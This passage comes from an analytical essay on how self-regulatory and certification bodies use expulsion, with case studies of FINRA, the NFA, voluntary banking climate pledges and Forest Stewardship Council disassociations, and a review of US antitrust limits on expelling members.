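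Over the same five years FINRA barred 1,102 individuals and expelled 19 firms. Most of the difference arises because FINRA has almost 200 registered brokers for every firm. In an average year it barred the equivalent of one broker in 2,800, so an individual was less likely to be barred than a firm was to be expelled. The totals therefore aren't good evidence that FINRA prefers to remove people and leave their employers alone.

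Expulsion used to be much more common. FINRA expelled 99 firms in the five years after a merger of two older regulators formed it in July 2007, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA's First Five Years*. Withum's *FINRA Disciplinary Review* lists 21, 30, 24, 18 and 31 expulsions from 2011 to 2015, or about one firm in 170 each year, five times the rate for 2020–2024. The number fell from 24 in 2016 to six in 2017, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *Finra restitutions more than doubled in 2017, disciplinary actions study finds*.

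FINRA has also been bringing fewer cases of every kind, but that explains only part of the fall in expulsions. New disciplinary actions dropped by about half between 2011–2015 and 2020–2024, while expulsions dropped by 85%. FINRA expelled one firm for every 60 actions it filed in the earlier period and one for every 193 in the later period. It may have counted actions somewhat differently in the two periods, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

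FINRA may have brought fewer cases because firms behaved better. In InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), Brian Rubin, a lawyer who helps compile an annual count of FINRA's cases, offered several other reasons: a rising stock market, fewer brokerages, and FINRA's efforts to resolve problems with firms before enforcement. Investor complaints give little support to the idea that conduct improved. FINRA received about 3,000 a year in 2011–2015 and more than 11,000 in most years since 2021. But the increase is weak evidence that members' conduct got worse, because many more people now trade and some complaints concern impostors or other outsiders.

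Many more firms leave FINRA than it expels. Between 2020 and 2024, 870 firms left, so expulsions could account for only about 2% of departures, compared with 9% in 2011–2015. Most departing firms presumably merged, closed or changed their line of business. Some, like Reid & Rudiger, may have been leaving because of an investigation, and those that left before FINRA finished its case would not be counted as expulsions.

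### Refusing to answer and failing to pay

Fraud can lead to expulsion, but ignoring a request for information does so more reliably. FINRA can suspend a firm or broker that doesn't respond, after giving notice. Under its rules, a firm that does nothing about the suspension for three months is automatically expelled, and an individual is automatically barred, without anyone having to prove that a customer was harmed.

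The effect is clearest among individuals. In its list of disciplinary actions for December 2025, FINRA (2025) named at least ten people it had barred for refusing or failing to provide information or testimony. One had lost his job on suspicion of making unauthorised sales and transferring a customer's money to his own creditors. He cooperated with the investigation at first and then stopped. FINRA barred him for the refusal, so it did not have to establish what had happened to the money.

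These are procedural breaches, like the chemical distributors' refusal to admit auditors. But the distributors could keep selling chemicals, perhaps to customers that asked fewer questions. Anyone who refuses to answer FINRA has to leave the brokerage business, so refusing makes sense only for someone who already plans to leave or expects the truth to be just as damaging. Removing members for procedural breaches can therefore protect customers from serious wrongdoers, provided that those removed must also leave the trade.

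FINRA has separate procedures for unpaid debts. It can cancel a firm's membership for not paying its dues, as it did to Torch Securities, a Texas firm, in October 2025. It lists cancellations separately from expulsions, so the table probably leaves out most firms removed for this reason. If a broker or firm does not pay a customer who wins in arbitration, FINRA can suspend the broker or firm, and it can also cancel a firm's membership. The December list included nine individuals suspended over unpaid awards, settlements or restitution. FINRA had lifted one of these suspensions after three and a half months. The threat works only on people who want to keep working in the industry, and it does little for the customers of a firm that has already closed.

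FINRA also relies on the threat of expulsion to collect fines. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect the fines it imposes. It can still exclude a member that does not pay, which is usually enough to make a working brokerage pay. As argued earlier, a member of a voluntary body will never pay more than its membership is worth. That limit applies to FINRA too, but FINRA membership is worth so much that the limit rarely matters. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025 and assumes no income from fines in its operating budget, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

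A FINRA bar does not always end a career in finance. Investment advisers, who charge for advice rather than trading for customers as brokers do, answer to the SEC or state regulators and need not belong to a self-regulatory body. The bar does not automatically apply to them, though a state may refuse to register someone FINRA has barred. Brokers from an expelled firm can also move to another member firm unless FINRA has barred them individually. FINRA has tried to limit this by requiring firms that hire many such brokers to record their telephone calls.

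### Small firms and large firms

FINRA classifies a firm with 150 or fewer registered brokers as small and one with 500 or more as large. At the end of 2025, 89% of its members were small. The 155 large firms made up 5% of members but had 83% of the registered brokers.

Small firms have long complained that FINRA singles them out because they cannot afford to fight back. An analysis by the law firm CSG Law, covered in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026), gives them some support. It counted 103 formal disciplinary actions against small firms in 2025, 27% more than in 2024, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30%. It also found that since 2020, actions had risen by more than 90% against small firms and fallen by about 32% against large ones. A FINRA spokesperson accepted that actions against small firms had increased over the longer period but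 disputed the size of the increase, saying there "most certainly has not been a 90% increase" and that FINRA's own analysis showed a "far more modest" one. The published reply gave no figure.

These trends do not establish that FINRA treats small firms unfairly, because large firms probably face more actions per firm. Small firms faced one action for every 27 firms. At that rate, the 155 large firms would have faced five or six actions in all of 2025. In October alone, FINRA fined the securities arms of Bank of America, Barclays and the Canadian bank CIBC, along with Interactive Brokers and Ally Invest, though some of these may have fewer than 500 registered brokers.

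The penalties differ more than the number of cases. FINRA's December list includes 20 firms fined a total of about $4.5 million and none expelled. Ally Invest paid the largest fine, $850,000, for failing to keep some messages to customers and to review at least 521,000 communications on time. FINRA had already warned it about a similar failure. In other 2025 cases that ThinkAdvisor described, Robinhood paid $26 million for several failings, including poor checks on customers' identities, and Goldman Sachs paid $1.4 million for misreporting 36.6 billion order events. Goldman's annual revenue exceeds $50 billion, so the fine can hardly have hurt it.

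FINRA does not appear to have expelled any of the big Wall Street firms. In 1996 its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, expelled Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage that had employed more than 1,000 brokers at its height. The expulsion followed years of disciplinary cases, and the firm's business depended heavily on manipulating the prices of small companies' shares. Expelling a bank with a few dishonest traders among tens of thousands of employees would be different, because it would punish many people who had done nothing wrong.

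FINRA's published totals do not give the size of each expelled firm, but even if none of the 20 it has expelled since 2020 was large, that would be weak evidence of favouritism. If every firm had been equally likely to be expelled, the chance that none of the 20 was large would be better than one in three. Small firms may also be slightly more likely to have bad records. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-17 Attachment D* (2019) counted the firms that met preliminary criteria it was developing to identify members with unusually poor histories for closer attention. In 2013 and again in 2014, 94% of those firms were small. However, the histories partly reflect FINRA's own past decisions about whom to discipline, so they do not show whether it has been fair.

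In the earlier model, a body spares large members because it needs their dues. That reason is weaker for FINRA than for a trade association, because if FINRA expelled a large brokerage, most of its customers would move to other members, which would then pay fees on the same business. Harm to customers is a better explanation. Robinhood has more than 20 million customers, and closing it would disrupt their savings to punish failings that a fine and new controls might correct. FINRA can also bar the individuals responsible and leave the firm open, though this is less useful when the violation was a decision by the whole company.

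For a large firm, then, e is close to zero however valuable its membership is, and deterrence depends on fines, bars against individuals and the SEC. The threat of expulsion still helps indirectly by giving the firm a reason to pay its fines. A FINRA-style body for frontier AI companies would have mostly large members, so it would probably also rely on fines, if it had the legal power to make members pay them.

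### Exclusion from futures trading

The National Futures Association does a similar job for futures firms and many retail currency brokers, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises it. Its members may not do customer futures business with a non-member that should be registered, so an excluded firm loses its trading partners as well as its permission to trade. This resembles the merchants' boycott that Greif described, except that members must take part even when it doesn't suit them.

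In February 2017 the association barred Forex Capital Markets (FXCM), one of the largest retail currency brokers in the United States. FXCM had told customers that it had no conflict of interest in their trades, but it received a large share of the trading revenue of a company that took the other side of many of them. The federal regulator imposed a $7 million penalty on FXCM and its founders at the same time. FXCM transferred its American accounts to a competitor and continued to operate abroad.

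The FXCM case shows that well-known firms can lose their membership too. It also suggests that removal was feasible because a competitor could quickly take over FXCM's customers and a government agency was acting against the company at the same time. But the exclusion applied only in the United States, so customers in other countries could still use FXCM.

Compulsory membership did not help the association detect fraud at Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, stole more than $200 million from customers and deceived auditors with forged bank statements for nearly 20 years. The association was responsible for auditing the firm, but the fraud came to light only in July 2012, as the association was introducing a system that obtained balances directly from banks. Exclusion would have ended Peregrine's business, but d was so low for most of those years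 that the threat had little effect.

### Pledges that a bank can leave

The same industry has several voluntary pledges with no law behind them. The Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006 with United Nations support, commit investors to considering environmental and social issues. In 2018 the organisation behind them introduced minimum requirements, including a responsible investment policy that covered more than half of a signatory's assets. Well over a hundred signatories fell short. The organisation gave them two years to improve, and in 2020 it delisted five of its more than 3,000 signatories.

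The two-year warning may have done more good than the delistings, since a firm could stay listed by writing a policy and putting someone in charge of it. Some pension funds prefer managers that have signed, so a delisted firm might lose clients. But it could still manage money, and the requirements tested whether it had a policy more than whether its investments did harm.

Banks that adopt the Equator Principles promise to assess the environmental and social risks of large projects, such as dams and pipelines, before financing them. The association that runs the scheme can delist a bank for not reporting. In early 2024, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo all left voluntarily, although Citigroup had helped draft the principles two decades earlier. They could still finance the same projects, and some said they would keep similar standards in their own policies. Leaving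 did the banks little harm, but it deprived outsiders of a common standard for comparing them.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance collapsed after a similar series of departures. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks that promised to cut the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. GLS, a German ethical bank, left early, in 2023, because other members were still financing new fossil fuel projects. When enforcement is weak, a conscientious member may decide that belonging harms its reputation and leave, which makes adverse selection worse.

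Between early December 2024 and early January 2025, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under pressure from Republican politicians, who accused such alliances of being hostile to fossil fuels and possibly breaking competition law. The remaining members voted in April to loosen the rules. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer, and Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The alliance ceased operations in October 2025.

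All six of those American banks own brokerages that belong to FINRA. They left the climate alliance within about a month and kept their customers and licences. Leaving FINRA would have meant closing or selling those brokerages, so they stayed and paid their fines.

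## Loss of the label, and the way back, in forest certification

A timber company can leave the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) as freely as a bank can leave a climate alliance, and it can still sell wood. But it can no longer use the FSC label, which some large customers require. Losing FSC membership can therefore cost a company much more than losing membership in a typical trade association, though less than expulsion from FINRA costs a brokerage. FSC has imposed this penalty on some very large companies, including two of Indonesia's largest paper producers.

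FSC's members vote in three chambers (environmental, social and economic), and a motion needs a majority in each, according to Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025). Corporate members sit in the economic chamber, so they can block a reform but cannot pass one alone.

### From complaint to disassociation

Independent certifiers can suspend or withdraw a certificate for ordinary breaches. Only FSC can disassociate from a company and its corporate group.

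FSC's *Policy for Association* lists six grounds for disassociation: illegal logging or timber trading, clearing natural forest, destroying areas of high conservation value, violating workers' rights, violating customary or human rights, and using genetically modified organisms in forestry except for research. The policy also covers a company's uncertified operations. Without that rule, a company could certify its best-run forest and clear the others. Vietnam Rubber Group lost its certificates in 2015 over uncertified operations in Cambodia, according to FSC's history of the case.

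Under the procedure FSC (2020) adopted, anyone can submit a complaint about a company. FSC first encourages the two sides to settle it through dialogue or mediation. If that fails and the evidence is substantial, FSC appoints outside investigators, who may visit the forest, interview witnesses and study maps of forest loss. The company has ten business days to respond to their report. A panel of three experts, drawn from a standing pool of six to nine, then considers the case. The panel can clear the company or let it stay on conditions, but only FSC's board can disassociate from it. The evidence of a violation must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than "more likely than not", and the company cannot appeal.

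A company can stay only if it has stopped the offending activity, no wood from that activity can enter FSC products, and keeping the company poses no significant risk to FSC's reputation. If it passes these tests, the panel considers how serious, prolonged and deliberate the violation was, and whether the company could do a lot of good in its sector or region by staying. This last factor could favour large companies, and it resembles the Canadian chemical association's argument that it would lose its influence over an offender by expelling it.

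FSC used to have fewer options. In 2015 its head of quality assurance, Stefan Salvador, said a company could only be "in or out", according to Preferred by Nature's *FSC Policy for Association in action* (2015). FSC has since used the milder penalty with WOB Timber, a German company. It opened the case itself in January 2023, after a court found that the company had imported sanctioned teak from Myanmar between 2008 and 2011. FSC let WOB Timber stay on condition that outside lawyers audit its more recent conduct. The lawyers found no breaches between 2018 and 2022 but recommended better timber tracking and stricter checks on business partners. The company had made these changes by November 2025, according to FSC (2025). A higher court had by then partly overturned the original ruling, so a quick expulsion might have been a mistake.

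### The companies FSC has expelled

FSC has disassociated from at least eight corporate groups. The list below combines its own case histories with press reports.

| Date | Company | Complainant | Ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Asia Pulp & Paper (APP) | None; FSC acted on public information | Destructive forestry | Began remedy process in May 2024 |
| May 2013 | Danzer | Greenpeace | A former subsidiary's conduct in the Democratic Republic of Congo | Readmitted August 2014 |
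| August 2013 | APRIL | Greenpeace, Rainforest Action Network, WWF Indonesia | Complaint over deforestation and social conflict | Began remedy process in November 2023; suspended since September 2025 |
| February 2015 | Dalhoff Larsen and Horneman (DLH) | Global Witness | Illegal timber from Liberia | Fully readmitted December 2017 |
| August 2015 | Vietnam Rubber Group | Global Witness | Illegal logging, forest clearance and rights violations in Cambodia | Began talks on returning in 2019 |
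| February 2017 | Holzindustrie Schweighofer | WWF Germany | Illegal timber from Romania | Readmitted November 2021 |
| July 2021 | Korindo | Mighty Earth | No agreement on how to verify improvements | FSC offered talks on returning |
| October 2023 | Harita | Forest Peoples Programme | Violations of workers' rights | Must complete remedy process to return |

Eight groups in 19 years is very few for a scheme with about 60,000 certificate holders. Phil Guillery, FSC's former director of system integrity, gave that figure in an interview that Holst published in *Former FSC Integrity Director*. But the eight include some of the largest companies in the business. APRIL is Indonesia's second-largest pulp and paper producer, and WWF described Schweighofer as one of Europe's largest wood companies. The model of a body's incentives described earlier predicted that it would prefer to expel small members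 instead.

FSC differs from a trade association in ways that could explain this. Campaign groups brought all seven of the formal complaints in the table, and they tend to choose well-known targets. They often publish their accusations before FSC decides, so an expulsion reveals little new, and R, the embarrassment of disclosure, is small. C, the credibility gained by enforcing the rules, is large, because a label is worth little if buyers distrust it. However, campaigners may never notice a small company that clears a remote forest. Peter Feilberg, the head of Preferred by Nature, a non-profit certifier, complained in 2015 that the choice of targets could seem arbitrary.

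FSC was still reluctant to expel Schweighofer. According to FSC's *Holzindustrie Schweighofer*, a panel found that the Austrian company had systematically traded illegally harvested Romanian timber for a long time and had paid bonuses that indirectly encouraged suppliers to cut more than they were authorised to. The panel recommended disassociation, but in December 2016 the board chose two months' probation, during which the company could still sell products under the label, Eco-Business' *FSC puts timber processor on probation after ‘scathing’ investigation* reported. The board disassociated from the company in February 2017, after new allegations emerged. WWF had kept pressing FSC during the probation, and without that pressure the company might have stayed.

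Korindo, an Indonesian-South Korean company, lost its association with FSC because nobody could confirm whether it had improved. Mighty Earth, a campaign group, accused it in 2017 of deforestation and human rights abuses in Indonesia. In 2019 FSC set conditions, and its board asked for independently verified progress, but FSC and Korindo could not agree on how to verify it. FSC's director general, Kim Carstensen, called this "an untenable situation", and the board ended the association, according to FSC (2021). FSC still praised Korindo's commitment to improving.

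The Korindo case resembles the chemical distributors' removal of members that refused an audit, but Korindo was already facing accusations of serious harm. Once FSC had made verification a condition of staying, it no longer had to prove that the harm was continuing. Such a condition helps any scheme whose members know much more about their own conduct than outsiders do, but it works only if the body insists on a deadline. Korindo kept its certificates for about four years after the complaint.

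Two companies gave up certificates before FSC reached a decision. APRIL withdrew from certification after the complaint against it in May 2013, but FSC disassociated from it anyway, according to Lesprom Network's *FSC ends association with the APRIL Group* (2013). Nearly a decade later, a Harita subsidiary gave up its certificate after inspectors made an unannounced visit and found breaches. Its withdrawal ended the mediation and prevented a full investigation, so the panel had to rely on the inspectors' report. FSC still expelled Harita after the panel found violations of workers' rights, but FSC (2023) acknowledged that the panel could not examine allegations about Indigenous peoples' rights and the destruction of valuable forest.

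### Repairing the damage

FSC set individual conditions for the first companies that returned. Danzer's case went fastest. A Forest Peoples Programme review recommended readmitting the company immediately if it committed to further measures, but FSC waited until it had completed them, the trade magazine TTJ reported. DLH had to compensate Liberian communities and let outsiders check how it screened its suppliers. Schweighofer had to trace logs back to where they were cut, return land to its lawful owners where the law required it, and pay into a fund for Romanian forests and communities. It also reimbursed FSC about €116,000 for the investigation, consultation and staff time, not counting the outside verifier's fees. That is trivial for a company of its size, so the main costs of expulsion must have come from losing the label and making the required changes.

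FSC now has a standard procedure, the Remedy Framework, for companies that want to return. Forest Peoples Programme's *The Forest Stewardship Councils Remedy Framework* sets out the main steps:

1. The company signs an agreement with FSC that establishes which parts of its corporate group must take part.
2. An independent assessor identifies the damage to forests and communities, known as the baseline assessment.
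3. The company negotiates a plan to repair the damage with the people it harmed, who can refuse their consent.
4. The company carries out the plan, and a separate verifier checks the results.
5. Once it has remedied the harms that communities consider most important, FSC decides whether it may return. The company must then pass an ordinary certification audit and finish the remaining repairs.

The company has to restore or conserve more forest than it destroyed. The written requirements are demanding, but Forest Peoples Programme, which has worked with affected communities in Indonesia for nearly 20 years, says that APRIL's process has omitted important steps. The group visited nine communities with local partners in November 2024 and reported that nobody was obtaining or verifying proper consent. It campaigns for these communities and is not a neutral auditor, but its criticism concerns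 the part of the procedure meant to protect them.

FSC has since suspended the processes of both Indonesian paper companies. In January 2025, APP and Domtar, an FSC-certified Canadian paper company, announced that Jackson Wijaya, Domtar's sole owner, would also become the sole owner of APP. This raised the question of whether Domtar belonged to the group that FSC had expelled in 2007. FSC suspended APP's process for a legal review, then extended the suspension in April because the law firm it had chosen had a conflict of interest involving Domtar, according to FSC (2025).

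FSC restarted the process in July, before the review had finished. Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper harms remedy process* reported that 13 campaign groups objected, because APP could begin assessing the damage before anyone had agreed which companies and forests to include. They wanted FSC to finish the review and revoke Domtar's certificates in the meantime. FSC replied that APP would have to make amends whatever the review concluded, and that further delay would hurt the people waiting for compensation. FSC's reply is a fair reason to start work on the forests that APP certainly controls, but not to leave undecided for long which companies belong to the group.

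FSC suspended APRIL's process in September 2025, days after a violent confrontation between an Indigenous community in North Sumatra and personnel of Toba Pulp Lestari, a company in APRIL's corporate group. APRIL (2025) called the suspension premature and argued that "remedy delayed is remedy denied". FSC had given much the same reason for restarting APP's process two months earlier. Stopping the process is almost the only penalty FSC can still impose on an expelled company, but it also delays payments to the company's victims.

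APRIL commissioned an independent investigation and drew up an action plan. On 3 June 2026, FSC decided that APRIL had met the conditions for lifting the suspension. But by then APRIL had announced that it would buy wood from PT Mayawana Persada and PT Industrial Forest Plantation, two companies that had recently cleared large areas of forest. FSC (2026) says it kept the suspension in place for this reason.

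APRIL had refused wood from land cleared after 2015 but now moved the cut-off date to the end of 2020, which it said matched FSC's standard. The new date does not answer the objection, because the two suppliers lost nearly 80,000 hectares of forest between 2015 and 2024, about two-thirds of it after 2020, according to satellite-based figures in Mongabay's *Pulp and paper giant APRIL’s supplier choices* (2026). APRIL said it needed the wood because the government had revoked the permits of four long-term suppliers, which affected about 15% of its supply in Riau province. It evidently valued a secure supply more than a faster return to FSC, which was still years away at best.

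Carstensen, who led FSC when it expelled Korindo, now advises APRIL. He acknowledged that buying from the two suppliers carried "clear risks" but argued that it could lead them, and eventually the whole Indonesian industry, to stop clearing forest. The campaign group Earthsight replied that the suppliers should repair the damage first. Carstensen also remains an individual member of FSC, with a vote on its policies. FSC has rejected suggestions that this is a conflict of interest, but his role at APRIL makes it harder for critics to trust the process.

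### Paid certifiers and hidden owners

Short of disassociation, enforcement depends on certifiers that timber companies choose and pay, so a strict certifier may lose clients to a more lenient one. In Brazil, auditors recommended suspending the certificate of a company called Samise in January 2024 because it had not fixed major breaches, but the certifier did not suspend it. When Earthsight asked why, FSC answered that such decisions were the certifier's responsibility. The case shows that an auditor's finding may have no effect on a company's certificate, though it does not prove that money influenced the decision.

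FSC's main safeguard is Assurance Services International, which checks the certifiers' work. Its inspectors made the unannounced visit to Harita's subsidiary, which suggests that a second layer of inspection can catch problems that the first leaves in place. Earthsight has nevertheless argued that certifiers can keep issuing bad certificates because FSC fails to deal with their mistakes. It cited Ukraine, where 29 organisations lost their certificates. Certifiers would have a much stronger reason to be strict if they lost their own accreditation after a few such failures.

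Complicated ownership makes it hard to know which companies an expulsion covers. Global Witness complained in 2014 that FSC did not check members' subsidiaries and that its policy was no more than a "gentleman's handshake". FSC now screens companies before they join, and since 2023 its policy has defined a corporate group by who controls each business rather than mainly by majority ownership. But establishing control can still take a long investigation, as the dispute over Domtar shows. Earthsight's *FSC must terminate negotiations with paper giant APRIL* alleges that Mayawana Persada was linked to Royal Golden Eagle, APRIL's parent group, well before APRIL announced that it would buy the company's wood.

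### False claims about labelled wood

A company can also use the label dishonestly without clearing any forest. Suppose a sawmill buys 100 cubic metres of certified wood and sells 300 as certified. An auditor checks the sawmill's invoices once a year, but FSC does not routinely compare them with the invoices of the sawmill's suppliers and customers, so the extra 200 may go unnoticed. Guillery estimated that 20–30% of FSC claims were false while he worked there, from 2011 to 2021, and said he had seen nothing to suggest the share had fallen. A current FSC official told Mongabay anonymously that the figure was probably higher.

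In October 2025, Earthsight estimated the value of the fraud at $10–30 billion a year, though Mongabay could not verify this. Earthsight also found that outsiders had apparently triggered nine of the ten fraud cases that FSC had confirmed on its website since 2017. While the area of certified forest had fallen by 30% since FSC ended certification in Russia and Belarus in 2022, the number of companies licensed to handle certified wood had risen by 37%. This mismatch is suspicious but not conclusive, because each company could be handling less wood. FSC attributed the growth in companies to demand.

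FSC (2025) responded that the estimates relied on outdated information and lacked verified evidence. It pointed to its growing use of wood testing and of "transaction verification", which means collecting the sales records of every company in a supply chain and checking whether the volumes match. Its best example is paulownia, a light wood used in snowboards. FSC found widespread irregularities, blocked several companies from certification, and in 2021 required sellers to trace paulownia back to a certified forest. A repeat check in 2022 found only one company making false claims. This is good evidence that FSC can clean up a supply chain once it looks closely. But Feilberg told Mongabay that each check takes one to two years and that the checks cover a tiny share of the trade.

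Even companies that FSC catches may not serve the full penalty. In October 2022 it blocked An Viet Phat, one of the world's largest makers of wood pellets, for false claims about large volumes. The block was meant to last three and a half years, but FSC let the company return after 14 months, according to Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025). FSC's rules allow an early return if a company corrects its systems, compensates for the falsely labelled products and pays a fee. This encourages companies to correct the problem, but it also reduces the penalty they can expect for cheating.

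According to Tree Frog Creative's *FSC Passed Motion to Control False Claims for FSC Products* (2025), FSC members voted in October 2025 to phase in a volume-tracking system that all certificate holders will eventually have to use. The economic chamber had voted down similar measures before, so its agreement this time was a real advance. The system could raise d, the chance of detection, more than any number of extra expulsions.

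### What expulsion changed

The best evidence that expulsion reduces sales comes from APP. Eco-Business reports that APP lost an estimated $300 million in a single year after FSC expelled it, as customers such as Staples, Woolworths and Walmart stopped buying. Some would probably have left anyway, because the revelations about APP's forestry that led FSC to act were already public. The effect of losing the label is also hard to separate from the effect of the campaigns against the company.

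APP did not reform quickly after losing those customers. In 2013, six years after its expulsion, it promised to stop deforestation, but it signed a remedy agreement only in 2024. Campaign groups say that its suppliers and companies linked to it have lost an area of forest the size of New York City since 2013. APRIL also remained outside the scheme for a decade before its remedy process began.

Expulsion seems to have influenced timber traders more than paper companies. FSC took Danzer back within 15 months, and John Nelson of Forest Peoples Programme, which had reviewed Danzer's progress for FSC, told TTJ that its changes set "a new benchmark" for certified logging companies in the Congo Basin. DLH agreed to pay Liberian communities $304,870, the full value of the illegal timber it had bought, according to Global Witness' *Danish timber giant kicked out of Forest Stewardship Council certification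 scheme*. Salvador observed in 2015 that expelled companies had "almost immediately" begun to address their problems, which was true of these two. They probably depended more on the label than the paper companies did, and they had less damage to repair.

The results at Schweighofer, now called HS Timber, are less clear. Independent verifiers concluded that it had met FSC's conditions, and FSC (2021) said that better tracing had significantly reduced the risk of illegal timber. WWF, whose complaint had led to the expulsion, disagreed. Its *HS ends disassociation with FSC* (2021) said that the company had not yet transparently shown that its checks were reliable.

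Expulsion can also do more harm to a company as it grows. When Royal Golden Eagle bought Vinda, a Chinese tissue maker, eight businesses in the Vinda group had to give up their FSC licences in September 2024, eleven years after FSC had expelled APRIL. The risk of losing licences at businesses it buys gives an expelled group a reason to make amends even if its existing customers do not care about the label, though it may also give the group a reason to hide what it owns.

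An expelled company can still seek a rival label, which weakens the penalty. The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) endorses national schemes, including one in Indonesia, and FSC's decisions do not bind it. In a letter that Earthsight published, Michael Berger of PEFC said it was working on stricter conditions for the Indonesian scheme, partly to deal with recent land clearance outside certified areas. A company under a scheme like Indonesia's might certify one plantation while clearing forest elsewhere, which FSC's policy on corporate groups forbids. If a customer accepts either label, the company may keep that customer after losing FSC's.

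## How competition law and fair procedure limit expulsion

Rival labels weaken FSC's penalty, but they may also help FSC in court, because American competition law is strictest when a group denies a competitor something it cannot get elsewhere.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. If an association's members vote to expel a rival, the rival can sue them for a group boycott. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning defendants cannot argue that the agreement did more good than harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing the effects on competition. Courts can judge an expulsion under either standard.

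A company that wins such a case receives three times its losses, plus its legal fees. In the earlier model of a body's incentives, K was the likely cost of a lawsuit by an expelled member. If the member's chance of winning is q and its losses equal V, the value of membership, then K is about 3qV before legal fees. A higher V therefore makes expulsion riskier for the body as well as more feared by members. For the $20 million membership in the earlier example, a 10% chance of defeat would cost the association $6 million on average. For a $200 million membership, the same chance would cost it $60 million, and q would probably be higher too, because courts are more suspicious of exclusion from something valuable.

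### Dress designers, a bond dealer and a stationer

The Fashion Originators' Guild had nearly every tool that the chemical makers' association lacked. It was an alliance of 176 makers of women's clothes who wanted to stop other manufacturers from selling cheap copies of their designs, which neither copyright nor patents protected. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the facts in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, audited its members' books, and ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It listed uncooperative retailers on red cards and fined members who supplied them. After one fine of $1,500, it warned members that the next would be $5,000.

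About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies. The threat was serious because Guild members sold more than 60% of women's garments that wholesaled for $10.75 or more. Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week* reports that the boycott reduced copying of dresses in the $16.75 range by 75%.

The Federal Trade Commission ordered the Guild to stop, and the Court unanimously upheld the order. The Guild had offered evidence that its boycott protected manufacturers, workers, retailers and shoppers from the harm done by copying. The Court held that the Commission did not have to hear this evidence, because the Guild's purpose was to destroy a form of competition. The Court also counted the Guild's tribunals against it, calling the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" that made and enforced its own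 rules for trade.

The next case involved Harold Silver, a securities dealer who had never been a member of the New York Stock Exchange. His two firms in Dallas used direct telephone lines to Exchange members to get prices quickly. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines. It gave Silver no warning and repeatedly refused to tell him why. He said one firm soon stopped operating and the other shrank.

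In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), a U.S. Supreme Court majority held that cutting Silver's phone lines to member firms would have been illegal *per se* in an ordinary industry. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 could have excused it, since Congress wanted exchanges to police their markets, but only if the Exchange had acted fairly. The Exchange lost because it had not told Silver the charges or let him answer them. The Court did not consider whether the Exchange's reasons were good.

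No government agency could review what the Exchange had done, and that mattered to the Court. It left open whether the answer would be different for the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, whose disciplinary decisions the SEC could review. In 1975, Congress gave the SEC similar power over the exchanges' decisions. Government review is a large part of why FINRA can put a brokerage out of business with much less antitrust risk than a purely private body would face.

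The case closest to an ordinary expulsion is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985. Northwest was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. In 1978 its members expelled Pacific without an explanation, notice or a hearing. Northwest later said that Pacific had broken the bylaws by not reporting a change of ownership. Pacific believed the real reason was that it also ran a wholesale business.

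An appeals court ruled that the expulsion was illegal *per se* because Northwest had offered no fair procedure. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that expulsion from a buying cooperative is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something businesses need to compete. Pacific had shown neither, so the Court sent the case back for review under the rule of reason. The Court added that the antitrust laws do not themselves require a hearing. The stock exchange had needed to act fairly because it was relying on securities law for an exemption from antitrust law, and Northwest did not need an exemption.

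Pacific could still buy from Northwest at the same prices as members. It lost a yearly rebate worth about $10,000 in 1978, or 0.13% of its $7.6 million in sales. The expulsion was easy to defend partly because it did so little damage, but the threat of such a small loss would not have deterred Pacific from breaking any rule that was expensive to follow.

### How to expel a member safely

A body first needs a rule that serves a legitimate purpose. In the Northwest case, the Court accepted that a duty to report changes of ownership could help the cooperative judge whether its members would pay their bills. The Court warned that an expulsion meant to punish a competitor would be "more troubling".

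The Federal Trade Commission made a similar distinction in 1979, when it ordered the American Medical Association to stop enforcing ethics rules that restricted doctors' advertising and solicitation of patients, but still allowed it to discipline doctors for deceptive advertising. The order took effect, with some changes, after the Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1982. An association can therefore regulate how its members compete, but it takes a much greater legal risk if its rules prevent competition.

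The criteria for expulsion should also be objective. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner alleged that an industry association had refused to approve its product after subjective tests influenced by competitors, and that gas companies had then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. A certification scheme is less exposed to such a claim if an independent laboratory or auditor could repeat its tests and get the same result, and if competitors do not make the decision. FSC's board answers to environmental and social groups as well as companies, so an expelled timber company would struggle to argue that its rivals had conspired against it.

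The member should receive written notice of the charges and evidence, and a hearing before people with no stake in the outcome. Even where antitrust law does not require these steps, state law may. In *Silver*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed many state decisions that held private associations liable for expelling members without these steps, whether or not the expulsion was justified. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), California's highest court held that an insurer must follow a fair procedure before removing a doctor from its approved lists if the insurer is powerful enough that removal would seriously impair the doctor's ability to practise.

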